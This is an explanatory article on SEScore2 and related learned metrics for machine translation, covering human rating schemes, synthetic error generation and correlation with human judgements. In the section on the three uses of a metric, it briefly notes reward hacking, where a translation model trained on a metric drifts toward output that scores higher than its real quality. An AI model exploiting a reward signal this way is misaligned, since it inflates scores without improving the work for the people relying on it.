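# Learned error-based metrics such as SEScore2 as training signals for translation

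## Translation errors, human ratings and automatic metrics

A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so developers of machine translation systems cannot check output against a single right answer. They rely instead on human ratings and on evaluation metrics, which are programs that score translations and are intended to agree with those ratings. Older metrics count the words that a translation shares with a reference, which is a trusted translation, usually by a human. Learned metrics are neural models trained on examples to predict the quality of a text. *SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) presented a learned metric trained on correct sentences with artificial mistakes put into them, so it can learn without human ratings. Developers use metrics of this kind to compare finished systems, correct individual translations and train translation models.

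### How people rate translations

Much of the public rating data comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for metrics. From 2017, its official method for human evaluation was direct assessment, in which a rater reads one segment, typically a sentence, and gives it a single overall score from 0 to 100. The method is cheap and raters need little instruction, but the score does not show what the rater objected to, and inexperienced raters overlook subtle errors.

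In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of raters and rating method affects judgements of translation quality. They had professional translators re-rate ten translations of each WMT 2020 news test set, some by machines and some by humans. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last, behind eight machine systems. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. Most of that reversal seems to come from the raters' expertise, because professionals who gave only a simple score from 0 to 6 also ranked the human translations first. The more detailed method that Freitag and colleagues recommend made a difference when judging single segments and systems close in quality.

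In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights each error, assigns it a category (such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style) and grades its severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, for instance by significantly changing the meaning. A minor error is noticeable but does neither. The score is the sum of the penalties, with 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to distinguish between them. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst five if there are more, so the maximum penalty is 25. A segment too garbled for raters to identify separate errors also receives 25.

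SEScore2 uses a simplified version of the scheme, with penalties written as negative numbers. Each minor error contributes −1 and each major error −5, with a minimum total of −25 per segment.

A short sentence shows the arithmetic. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, use the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano." ("We don't speak Italian.") with the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" A strict rater might score it like this:

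| Marked words | Problem | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The Italian verb means "we speak" | Major | −5 |
| Spanish | The source names Italian | Major | −5 |
| ! | The source ends with a full stop | Minor | −1 |
| **Total** | | | **−11** |

A more lenient rater could call the change from "we" to "I" minor, for a total of −7. The full scheme of Freitag and colleagues subtracts only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, so the strict rater's total would be −10.1.

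Disagreement of this sort is common even among trained raters. In the English-to-German data of Freitag and colleagues, the six professionals' average scores lay within about 20% of the mean, and in the Chinese-to-English data within about 30%. Raters agree less on where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the error spans (the stretches of words marked as wrong) of different human raters and found an overlap of at most 0.51 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when only one rater marks something. According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors that highly skilled professional translators found in the same material, while the professionals caught 90% of what WMT's raters had marked. A metric trained on human ratings or validated against them reflects these disagreements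 and omissions.

MQM is also slow and expensive. Freitag and colleagues cite guidelines that put the cost at roughly one US dollar per segment with three raters, and a reliable ranking took an estimated 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. WMT has since moved most of its evaluation to a protocol introduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), in which raters mark error spans and severities but not categories, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. This was 32% faster than MQM and produced higher agreement between raters. In 2025 WMT used it for 14 of 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues showed raters several translations of the same document together, which reduced both rating time and noise. WMT adopted the contrastive version in 2026, and its raters marked 561,481 error spans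 in the output of 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026).

### From matching words to predicting ratings

Even half a million marked errors cover only the translations that people have rated. A developer who changes a system every day needs a score within minutes, and for two decades that score usually came from BLEU. BLEU computes the share of a translation's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. A related metric, chrF, matches sequences of characters instead, so "speaks" gets partial credit when the reference has "speak".

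Resemblance to one reference, which both BLEU and chrF measure, is a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian", the translation "We don't speak Spanish" matches on three of its four words and two of its three word pairs. "None of us speaks Italian" matches on one word of five and no word pairs. BLEU therefore scores the translation that names the wrong language higher than the correct one, and chrF's partial credit for "speaks" is too small to reverse the order. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, describe the general problem that metrics built on word overlap cannot properly reward a rewording that keeps the meaning. This weakness matters most when comparing good systems, because their differences seldom involve obviously wrong words.

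Learned metrics replace the counting rule with a model fitted to human judgement. BLEURT starts from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and trains it first on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings. BLEURT takes the reference and the translation and predicts a rating.

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input. Its developers trained separate versions to predict direct assessments, MQM scores and how much a human had to edit the translation to repair it.

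Both depend on human ratings, which become outdated. Sellam and colleagues point out that translation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Ratings are also scarce outside the languages, subjects and tasks that WMT covers. These problems motivate metrics such as SEScore2, which can learn without such ratings.

### Rating-free and reference-free

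A metric can be trained without human ratings, or it can score without a reference, and neither implies the other. Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, call a learned metric unsupervised if it was trained without human ratings, whatever inputs it takes when scoring. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, use "reference-free" to describe only the inputs at scoring time. They add that many reference-free metrics are still costly because they were trained on large collections of human judgements.

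| | Needs a reference when scoring | Needs no reference when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on human ratings** | BLEURT, COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 |
| **Not trained on human ratings** | SEScore2, BERTScore | GEMBA-v2 |

COMET-22 is a later version of COMET. CometKiwi-22, a related metric, is trained on the same ratings but takes only the source and the translation as input. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words in a translation and a reference, and is not trained on ratings. GEMBA-v2 uses a general-purpose language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge the translation against the source.

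SEScore2 is trained without human ratings, but it needs a good reference for each segment it scores. Xu and colleagues used MQM-rated translations from WMT 2020 only as a development set, the data on which researchers compare settings before the final test. They deliberately chose a reference-based design. Because the metric does not use the source, it works equally well when the source is a recording or a table of data, so the same model can score speech translation or text written from a database.

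### Measuring agreement with Kendall correlation

To find out whether a metric is any good, researchers compare its scores with human ones. The scales often differ, so they commonly compare only the order, using Kendall correlation. The calculation looks at every pair of translations and asks whether the metric and the human raters prefer the same one. A pair on which they agree is concordant and a pair on which they disagree is discordant. In the form that Rei and colleagues use,

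τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant).

The result is 1 if the metric orders every pair as the humans do, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if it is right as often as it is wrong.

Take three translations of the Italian sentence, with scores from a human rater and from an imaginary metric:

| Translation | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A: We don't speak Italian. | 0 | −0.5 |
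| B: We don't speaks Italian. | −1 | −6 |
| C: I don't speak Spanish! | −11 | −4 |

The human and the metric both rank A above B and C. They disagree on the order of B and C because the metric penalized a minor grammar error more heavily than output in the wrong language. With two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The size of the mistake doesn't affect τ, which would be the same if the metric had given C a score of −5.9.

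This comparison is at segment level, since each score belongs to one translation of one segment. For a system-level comparison, suppose that A, B and C come from three translation systems that have each translated a thousand segments. Researchers average each system's human scores and its metric scores over all thousand segments, then check whether the two sets of averages rank the systems in the same order. Correlations are usually higher at system level because misjudgements of single segments partly cancel in an average, provided that they do not all favour the same system. For the metrics entered at WMT 2020, Freitag and colleagues report an average Kendall correlation with MQM of 0.637 at system level and 0.228 at segment level for English to German, and 0.443 and 0.298 for Chinese to English.

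If no scores are tied, a metric with a segment-level correlation of τ orders (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs of translations correctly. On Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2021, Xu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.134 for BLEU, 0.158 for chrF, 0.291 for BLEURT and 0.290 for COMET. BLEU thus ordered roughly 57% of pairs correctly and the two learned metrics about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning from ratings helped, but the learned metrics still disagreed with the human raters on about a third of pairs.

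Learned metrics have not outperformed string-based ones everywhere. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, which replaced Kendall correlation with newer measures of pairwise agreement, chrF scored 0.554 at segment level and COMET-22 scored 0.539, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and do not settle on a cause, but they note that the texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were paragraph-length, and the languages were more varied than before. A learned metric can be less accurate on text unlike its training data, a problem chrF avoids because it only counts characters and needs no training. WMT (2026) accordingly kept BLEU and chrF among its planned baselines, alongside COMET-22 and several large language models.

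### Three uses of a metric

The oldest use of automatic metrics is measuring translation quality. A developer runs two systems on the same test set, averages the metric's scores for each and keeps the system with the better average. Because only the averages matter, a metric with modest segment-level accuracy can still be useful.

A metric can also guide a correction. If it marks "Spanish" as a major error in "I don't speak Spanish!", a person or a language model can change that word and score the sentence again to check whether the change helped. Even a score alone can help somewhat, because a program can generate several candidate translations and keep the one with the highest score. Both uses require the metric to be accurate on the individual sentence.

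The third use is to supply the reward in training, the number that training is meant to increase. The translation model produces a translation, the metric scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring translations more probable. Over many sentences, the model shifts towards whatever scores well, including translations that score higher than their quality merits, a problem known as reward hacking. SEScore2 is rating-free but not reference-free, so unlike a reference-free metric, it can supply rewards only where each source sentence comes with a trusted translation.

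## How SEScore2 makes mistakes and grades them

A reference-based metric learns from examples that each contain a correct sentence, a flawed version of it and a score for the flawed version. Because correct sentences are plentiful and human scores are scarce, SEScore and its successor, SEScore2, automatically add errors to correct sentences and calculate the scores from those errors. They use the simplified MQM scheme of −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. These synthetic errors are useful for training only if they resemble the mistakes of real translation systems and a program can tell the minor ones from the major ones.

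### SEScore: errors written by language models

The program that Xu and colleagues built for SEScore in 2022 changes a sentence in up to five steps. At each step it picks one of four edits at random:

- An insertion adds a word or a phrase.
- A deletion removes a short run of words.
- A replacement puts new words in place of one word or a short run.
- A swap exchanges two words that stand at most four positions apart.

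Two language models supply the new words. XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained to predict hidden words from their context, fills in single words, and the program picks at random among its four most likely predictions. mBART, which was trained to restore damaged text, generates longer phrases. The program records which positions it has changed so that no edit overwrites an earlier one. Every mistake therefore remains in the finished sentence, and the sentence's score is the sum of the grades for each edit.

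The grade of a step depends on whether the sentence kept its meaning, which the program tests through entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A third language model estimates ρ(a, b), the probability that sentence a entails sentence b. If zᵢ is the sentence after step i, and zᵢ₋₁ the sentence just before it, the grade is

Sᵢ = −1 if ρ(zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ) ≥ 0.9 and ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁) ≥ 0.9, and −5 otherwise.

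The entailment test runs in both directions because one direction can miss a loss of information. "She bought a red car" entails "She bought a car", but the reverse does not hold, so removing "red" counts as a major error. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 because it agreed best with the severity ratings in their validation data. In their example, two major and two minor edits give a sentence a score of −12.

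The entailment models SEScore uses learn from examples in which punctuation hardly matters, and SEScore handles punctuation errors poorly. The entailment test also limited SEScore to the 15 languages for which an entailment model was available, although XLM-RoBERTa covers about 100.

When they developed SEScore2, Xu and colleagues were more concerned about the language models that wrote the errors. Training data written by such a model reflects the model's biases and lacks variety. There were already signs of this in SEScore's results, where insertions contributed relatively little to the metric's accuracy. Xu and colleagues suspected that a language model given the rest of the sentence mostly inserts words that fit, so few insertions would change the meaning and the metric would be trained on few seriously misleading additions. The method was also slow. One GPU needed half an hour to produce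 10,000 sentences, so five million would have taken more than ten days.

SEScore2 is designed to make large numbers of hard negatives without a text-generating model. Xu and colleagues use this term for fluent sentences with the wrong meaning and for sentences with the right meaning but a small flaw. Real translation systems make these errors more often than they produce sentences like "The minister signed the new banana agreement", which result from inserting random words. Random insertion would be faster and free of any model's biases, but a pretrained language model can already detect that such sentences are odd, so the metric learns little from them.

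### Borrowing errors from similar sentences

SEScore2 takes the wrong words from other real sentences. If a text collection contains both "I like dogs" and "I like cats", replacing "dogs" with "cats" gives a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, without needing a model to generate text.

SEScore2 starts with a sentence pair from a translation corpus, a collection of texts with their translations. For the English version of the metric, Xu and colleagues gathered 20 million Chinese-English pairs from United Nations documents, news and other sources, and sampled 5 million of them. For the German and Japanese versions, they sampled 4.5 million and 5 million pairs with English sources. The program puts mistakes into the target-language sentence, such as the English one in a Chinese-English pair, and doesn't use the source sentence until the grading.

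Next, the program looks for sentences that resemble the English one. It uses LASER, an encoder that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. The search covers 40 million English sentences, half from Wikipedia and half from news and other parallel texts, and returns the 128 nearest neighbours.

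Comparing each of five million sentences with 40 million others would take 200 trillion comparisons. FAISS, a search library, avoids most of them by dividing the collection into regions and compressing the embeddings. In *WikiMatrix*, Schwenk, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019) used LASER and FAISS to find translated sentences in Wikipedia, and compression shrank their English embeddings from 513 gigabytes to 9.2. Xu and colleagues still needed 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors to build the English index, 48 for the Japanese and 24 for the German.

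Some of the 128 neighbours may have little in common with the sentence, so the program needs a rule for discarding them. A minimum cosine similarity would be unreliable because cosine values are not comparable from one sentence to the next. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) demonstrated this in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* with two French sentences and their nearest English neighbours. A sentence listing farm products had four neighbours with similarities between 0.808 and 0.818, all about other crops and none a translation. For the other sentence, the nearest neighbour was a correct translation with a similarity of only 0.737, and the next one scored 0.499. Any fixed threshold that accepted the correct translation would also have accepted the four wrong ones.

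Artetxe and Schwenk's remedy was to ask how far a pair stands out from its surroundings. Let a(x) be the average cosine similarity between sentence x and its k nearest neighbours. The margin of two sentences x and y is then

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ½[a(x) + a(y)].

When the average includes only the French sentence's neighbours, the best match for the farm products gets a ratio of about 1.00 and the correct translation gets 1.33. SEScore2 applies the same formula within one language and requires a margin of 1.06, so a neighbour must be at least 6% more similar to the original sentence than the two sentences are, on average, to their own neighbours. In preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues found that this setting retrieved sentences with a similar structure or meaning. The program then picks a qualifying neighbour at random, so that remote ones are used as often as close ones.

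The margin may also discard some useful material. Schwenk and colleagues expected it to exclude many short sentences that differ only in a name, such as "*NAME* was born on *DATE* in *CITY*", because each has many near-copies and none stands out. This suited them because they wanted varied translations. But a metric has to detect a wrong name or date, and these near-copies would be a good source of such errors.

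Once it has a neighbour, the program compares the two sentences by edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. These edits become candidates for synthetic errors. The program adds random deletions to these candidates where the two sentences agree. It has no equivalent of SEScore's swap.

The program applies a random selection of one to five edits from the neighbour, because applying all of them would reproduce the neighbour, which is usually a correct sentence about something else. The result is mostly the original sentence with a few parts from the neighbour, and the number of errors varies between examples. Xu and colleagues report that five million sentences take less than ten minutes on ordinary processors. That time excludes the index and presumably the grading, which needs a neural network.

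### Grading the edits

SEScore compared the sentences before and after each edit, so it measured later edits against a sentence that earlier edits had damaged. SEScore2 grades each edit on its own against the original sentence. It uses one rule for insertions and replacements and another for deletions, because deletions leave no new words to examine.

For insertions and replacements, SEScore2 uses XLM, a model introduced in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019). XLM was trained on sentences paired with their translations, with some words hidden in both, and learned to recover the hidden words. For example, when the English context was not enough to identify a hidden English word, XLM could use the French translation. XLM can therefore estimate how well a word fits both the surrounding sentence and the source.

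To grade an edit, the program gives XLM the source sentence s and the English sentence with the changed place hidden, written x₋ₘ below. It then reads off the probability that XLM assigns to each of the new tokens t₁ to tₘ (tokens are the words or parts of words that the model works with) and takes the mean:

p = (1/m) · [P(t₁ | s, x₋ₘ) + … + P(tₘ | s, x₋ₘ)]

S = −1 if p ≥ 0.1, and −5 if p < 0.1.

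Xu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a Chinese sentence that means "I like dogs" and an edit that replaces "dog" with "cat" in the English translation. "Cat" would be likely from the English context alone, but the Chinese sentence mentions dogs, so XLM should give "cat" a very low probability, which makes the error major. The method therefore needs translated pairs for training, even though the finished metric doesn't use the source sentence.

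Probability is only a proxy for meaning. If a source word has several good translations, they share the probability among them, so a correct but less common one can fall below 0.1 and be penalized five points. Xu and colleagues had no human severity grades for the synthetic sentences, so they could not measure how often this happens. They checked the threshold indirectly by labelling 200,000 sentences per language with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training a metric on each set of labels and comparing the metrics' agreement with human ratings. The choice of threshold made little difference, which they attribute to words that do not fit getting probabilities around 0.01, far below all four thresholds. The check supports 0.1 as a reasonable setting, but it would not reveal a type of edit that XLM misjudges at every threshold.

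Deletions get their grade from TF-IDF, a measure of word importance long used in search engines. It multiplies the frequency of a word in the text at hand by a factor that is larger the fewer texts in a collection contain the word. "The" has a low weight and "earthquake" a high one. The program takes the largest weight w among the deleted words:

S = −1 if w ≤ 1, and −5 if w > 1.

Removing an article is thus a minor error, and removing a specific noun is a major one. The rule does not depend on the deleted word's role in its sentence. "Not" is a common word and probably has a low weight, but deleting it from "They did not sign" reverses the meaning. SEScore's entailment test was better suited to such a case, since neither sentence entails the other.

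### One sentence worked through

The following example uses invented sentences and invented values for p and w. Suppose the program has drawn a Chinese sentence with this English translation:

*The minister signed the new trade agreement in Berlin on Monday.*

Among the neighbours that pass the margin test, it happens to pick this one:

*The minister signed the new trade deal in Vienna late on Friday.*

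The comparison yields four edits, and the program adds one random deletion. It then selects three of the five.

| Possible edit | Selected | Invented value | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "agreement" with "deal" | Yes | p = 0.30 | −1 |
| Replace "Berlin" with "Vienna" | Yes | p = 0.002 | −5 |
| Insert "late" before "on" | No | | |
| Replace "Monday" with "Friday" | No | | |
| Delete the second "the" | Yes | w = 0.4 | −1 |
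| **Label** | | | **−7** |

The damaged sentence reads:

*The minister signed new trade deal in Vienna on Monday.*

The program stores the original sentence as the reference, the damaged one as the translation and −7 as the score. A human rater would probably agree with the deductions for "Vienna" and the missing article, but would deduct nothing for "trade deal", which is a good synonym for "trade agreement". SEScore2's rules deduct at least one point for every edit, so the score is one point too low, though the wrong city still accounts for most of it.

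### Perfect and catastrophic translations

Damaged sentences have labels between −1 and −25. The metric also needs examples of translations that deserve 0. A perfect translation often differs from the reference in wording, but the program cannot guarantee that a rewording it produces is correct.

Xu and colleagues adopted a substitute from *SimCSE* (2021), a method for training sentence embeddings. It relies on dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random part of a neural network during training. If the same sentence passes through the network twice, different parts are switched off each time, so the two embeddings differ slightly. SEScore2 treats them as the embeddings of a reference and a perfect paraphrase, and labels the pair 0. The small differences matter in SimCSE, where the quality of the trained embeddings fell sharply when both passes used the same dropout pattern and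 produced identical embeddings.

Dropout noise is a poor substitute for a paraphrase because it changes no words. Every training pair with different wording is labeled −1 or lower. If SEScore2 gives a correct rewording a good score, this is mainly because its language model already represented the two phrasings similarly before this training.

For the lowest scores, the program pairs a reference with an unrelated sentence from the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. It labels these pairs −50, twice the worst score in the human scheme. Xu and colleagues wanted a clear gap between bad translations and unrelated sentences, and they report that the exact value matters little.

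### The scoring model

The labelled pairs serve to train a model that takes a reference and a translation and returns a score. Its main part is a pretrained multilingual language model, which processes the two sentences separately and produces an embedding for each token. Averaging these embeddings gives one list of numbers for the reference, u, and another for the translation, v. The model then calculates two comparisons position by position and joins them into one list:

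h = [u ⊙ v, u − v],

where ⊙ means that each number in u is multiplied by the number in the same position in v. The product is large where both sentences are strong in the same feature, and the difference is large where they diverge. A small neural network, the regressor, turns h into a predicted score ŝ. Training reduces the squared error (ŝ − s)², where s is the label. If the model predicts −4 for the sentence with the trade deal, whose label is −7, the squared error is 9, and the training procedure adjusts both the regressor and the language model to shrink it.

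Xu and colleagues tried both RemBERT and XLM-RoBERTa as the base model and chose RemBERT, which led to closer agreement with human ratings. They trained it for 15,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 3.8 million examples.

The program that made the training data recorded the place and grade of every edit, but the scoring model learns only from the total, so it can return −7 without showing that "Vienna" is the problem. Averaging also gives a single wrong word less influence in a long sentence than in a short one. SEScore, which has the same architecture, failed on a passage of more than 100 words, and Xu and colleagues suspected that a single embedding could not hold enough detail about so much text.

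A last step makes the scores readable. The regressor ends in a mathematical function that squeezes its output into a narrow range, so a raw score does not correspond to a number of errors. To restore the scale, Xu and colleagues calculate two averages from Wikipedia sentences. The lower one, l, is the mean raw score of a million random pairs, and the upper one, h₀, is the mean raw score of a million sentences paired with themselves under dropout. The rescaled score is

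50 · [(raw − l) / (h₀ − l) − 1].

A raw score equal to h₀ becomes 0 and one equal to l becomes −50. For example, if the averages were l = −0.8 and h₀ = 0.6, a raw score of 0.46 would become −5, the penalty for one major error. Rescaling keeps translations in the same order, so it doesn't affect a Kendall correlation.

### Synthetic errors since SEScore2

SEScore2 borrows words from real sentences, but the resulting errors are not necessarily ones that translation systems make. Replacing "Berlin" with "Vienna" produces a fluent error, but modern systems seldom confuse two capitals. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* for reference-free metrics, for which human ratings are also scarce.

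Geng and colleagues compared two earlier ways of making errors with one of their own. The first, MQMQE, hides random stretches of a reference and fills them with unsuitable words from a translation model, which makes the text less fluent and often cuts phrases in half. The second, InstructScore, uses GPT-4 to write errors of a given severity. Its sentences are fluent and its labels accurate, but they say the errors look unnatural, unlike those an advanced translation system makes.

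ADSQE has a translation model translate the source sentence, so that the errors are real translation errors. A search procedure keeps the words of the reference wherever the model gives them a high enough probability. Without it, the output would contain many synonyms that a program could not distinguish from mistakes. Words that match the reference count as correct. For the rest, a second translation model sets the severity from the probability it assigns to each word, much as XLM does in SEScore2. The program then extends each marked stretch to a complete phrase, because human raters tend to mark whole phrases.

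With only synthetic training data, ADSQE reached a Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement in ranking, like Kendall's) of 0.358 with human scores for English to German, compared with 0.241 for MQMQE and 0.121 for InstructScore. InstructScore had only 10,000 training examples, while the other two had 500,000. When ADSQE also used 10,000, it still led InstructScore by 0.143, but it was slightly worse at identifying wrong words.

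Geng and colleagues had a translation model grade its own output, and it marked 1.6% of the words as wrong. When a second, stronger model graded the first model's output, it marked 19.2%, and the correlation of the resulting metric rose from 0.259 to 0.358. A model gives high probabilities to words it has just chosen. SEScore2 avoids this problem because XLM grades words it did not generate.

The other experiment compared three translation models of different strengths as sources of errors. The strongest made errors in only 0.6% of words, which left a metric little to learn from, and the medium-strength model gave the best training data. Collecting natural mistakes therefore becomes less productive as translation systems improve, whereas SEScore2's program can make as many errors as needed.

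More recent work often combines machine translations with labels from another model. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) passes a text through a series of languages and translation systems to degrade it gradually, then labels the results with xCOMET, a learned metric. According to the paper, a metric trained on these labels inherits any blind spot of xCOMET, and the method produces more vocabulary and grammar errors than inconsistencies across sentences. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) uses a language model to mark errors according to MQM and discards the least severe ones, because such models are too sensitive to small flaws. COMET-style metrics trained on these labels performed competitively for Chinese to English and English to German.

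Even where human labels exist, they are not always the better choice. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on its translation model, says that training error detection on human labels alone barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the raters were inconsistent. Cohere switched to real translation errors marked by a strong language model. Damaged references also remain in use. *HydraQE* (2026), a metric for speech translation, learns partly from reference translations that a program has corrupted in several ways, each with its own target score, and partly from machine translations scored by two large metrics.

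Errors in real translations are more realistic than SEScore2's synthetic ones, but their labels are less certain. SEScore2's program makes every change itself and records its exact location, so it only has to estimate the severity. A language model annotating a real translation must also estimate whether there is an error at all, and any type of mistake it regularly misses is labelled as correct in the training data.

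## How closely SEScore2 agrees with human raters

The case for SEScore2 depends on whether its scores match human ratings of real system output. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2023 on translation, speech translation, data-to-text generation (turning database entries into sentences) and dialogue. For each task, they compared SEScore2 with other metrics by their segment-level Kendall correlation with human ratings.

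### The 2023 tests

For Chinese to English and English to German, Xu and colleagues used MQM ratings of news and TED talks from WMT 2021. For German to English, they hired three linguists, who marked about 1,000 news translations while seeing the source but no reference. The speech test used ratings of four English-to-Japanese systems under a Japanese variant of MQM. In the other two tests, raters judged several aspects of each text, such as fluency and correctness.

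| Test | Rated outputs (approx.) | SEScore2 | BLEURT | COMET | SEScore | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 15,300 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.240 |
| English to German | 14,300 | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.215 |
| German to English | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.174 |
| English speech to Japanese | 470 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.198 |
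| Data-to-text | 3,000 | 0.182 | 0.168 | – | 0.155 | 0.163 |
| Dialogue | 200 | 0.233 | 0.229 | – | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| **Average** | | **0.279** | **0.278** | – | **0.246** | **0.201** |

PRISM needs no human ratings. It uses a translation model to estimate how probable the translation is as a paraphrase of the reference, and vice versa. COMET has no result in the last two tests because they have no source sentence to translate, which COMET needs as input.

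SEScore2's average lead over BLEURT is 0.001, or about one more pair in 2,000 ordered correctly. It trails BLEURT on English to German, German to English, and speech, and leads on the other three tests. The average gives 200 dialogue outputs the same weight as 15,300 Chinese-to-English translations. Averaged over the four translation tests alone, BLEURT leads by 0.318 to 0.315. Xu and colleagues report that SEScore2's leads on data-to-text and dialogue are statistically significant, although the dialogue lead is only 0.004.

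The result is better described as a tie, which was an achievement for a metric trained without human ratings. SEScore2 had the highest correlation of any such metric in all six tests. It also beat COMET by a wide margin on Japanese speech translation. Xu and colleagues suggest that COMET did poorly there because its training data contained no ratings for English to Japanese.

Raters scored each aspect of a text separately, and SEScore2's advantage over BLEURT in agreeing with them was greater for how a text reads than for whether its content is right. On data-to-text, its lead was largest in fluency (0.179 against 0.154) and smallest in correctness (0.157 against 0.155). On dialogue, it led in naturalness, but BLEURT agreed better with raters about how informative the text was (0.254 against 0.225).

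### Learning from ratings in one domain

Xu and colleagues used the WMT 2021 data to compare news with TED talks, whose language is more informal and less fluent. The human ratings used to train BLEURT and COMET all came from news. To see what such ratings contribute, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned SEScore2, continuing its training on 350,000 English and 59,000 German ratings of news translations from WMT 2017 to 2019. The correlations below are averages over Chinese to English and English to German.

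| Metric | News | TED talks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.305 | 0.243 | −0.062 |
| COMET | 0.300 | 0.240 | −0.060 |
| SEScore2 | 0.287 | 0.265 | −0.022 |
| SEScore2, fine-tuned on news ratings | 0.312 | 0.229 | −0.083 |

Fine-tuning on human ratings made SEScore2 the best of these metrics on news and the worst on TED talks. Xu and colleagues conclude that ratings from one domain can fit a metric closely to that domain and make it worse on others. The ratings were direct assessments, but the tests used MQM. This mismatch might also have done some harm, though it should have hurt the results on news too, and those improved.

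The drop from news to talks is not entirely due to the metrics' training. It occurs only in Chinese to English, where even BLEU, which is not trained, fell from 0.176 to 0.092. In English to German, BLEU rose from 0.083 to 0.113 and BLEURT stayed at 0.252. The Chinese-to-English talks had one rater per segment and the news had two, so noisier human scores may explain part of the drop. The order of the metrics is better evidence of a domain effect, because SEScore2 was behind BLEURT on news and ahead of it on talks in both directions.

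Other evaluations make it unlikely that training on human ratings generally harms a metric outside its training domain. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) compared metrics on news, social media, e-commerce and conversation, and found that those trained on ratings were more accurate and were robust across domains. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that COMET and MetricX, another metric trained on ratings, agreed with raters better than BLEU and chrF++ did, even though neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto.

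These findings are compatible with the fine-tuning test, because a metric can lose some generality when it is trained on human ratings and still be better than the alternatives. The range of text that the ratings cover also matters. In 2022, WMT encouraged developers to use its 2021 MQM ratings, which covered TED talks as well as news. Xu and colleagues tested only added ratings that came from news.

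### What each part of the method contributes

Xu and colleagues also trained versions of SEScore2 with parts of the method removed. When they replaced the words borrowed from similar sentences with random ones, the correlation with human ratings fell by more than half, which supports their argument against inserting random words.

To isolate the effect of the severity labels, they trained versions that counted each error equally:

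- With only insertions and replacements from similar sentences, the metric reached 0.308 on news and 0.219 on talks.
- With only deletions, it reached 0.189 and 0.123.
- With all edits together, the news result was 3.2% higher than with insertions and replacements alone.

These figures are probably for Chinese to English, where the finished metric reached 0.347 on news.

Adding severity labels to the full set of edits raised the correlation by a further 6.9% on news and 17.9% on talks. On news, the labels added 4.9% for insertions and replacements, which SEScore2 grades with a neural network, and 51.9% for deletions, which it grades with a simple measure of word importance. The gain for deletions would bring the deletion-only metric to a correlation of about 0.29, not far below the version with retrieved words and no severity labels, so learning which missing words matter was a large part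 of what the metric needed.

Accuracy rose sharply up to one million synthetic examples, then by 1% to 2.5% with each of the second and third million, and by about 0.5% with the fourth. The choice of base model had an effect of similar size. RemBERT gave correlations 0.008 to 0.021 higher than XLM-RoBERTa, which is more than SEScore2's average lead over BLEURT.

An improved correlation shows that the severity labels are useful, but not that they are accurate. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because no dataset allows a direct check of the labels' accuracy. Existing MQM data contains graded errors, but often several in one sentence, which makes it hard to test the grade of one error in isolation. Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds partly by using 50 single-error examples they had written themselves.

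Xu and colleagues also had no MQM-rated test sets for low-resource languages, which have little available text or data. Many of these languages lack the translated sentence pairs that SEScore2 needs to grade insertions and replacements. The version without severity labels still outperformed PRISM and BERTScore in the languages they tested, so they consider it a possible substitute, but they have not tested it on a low-resource language.

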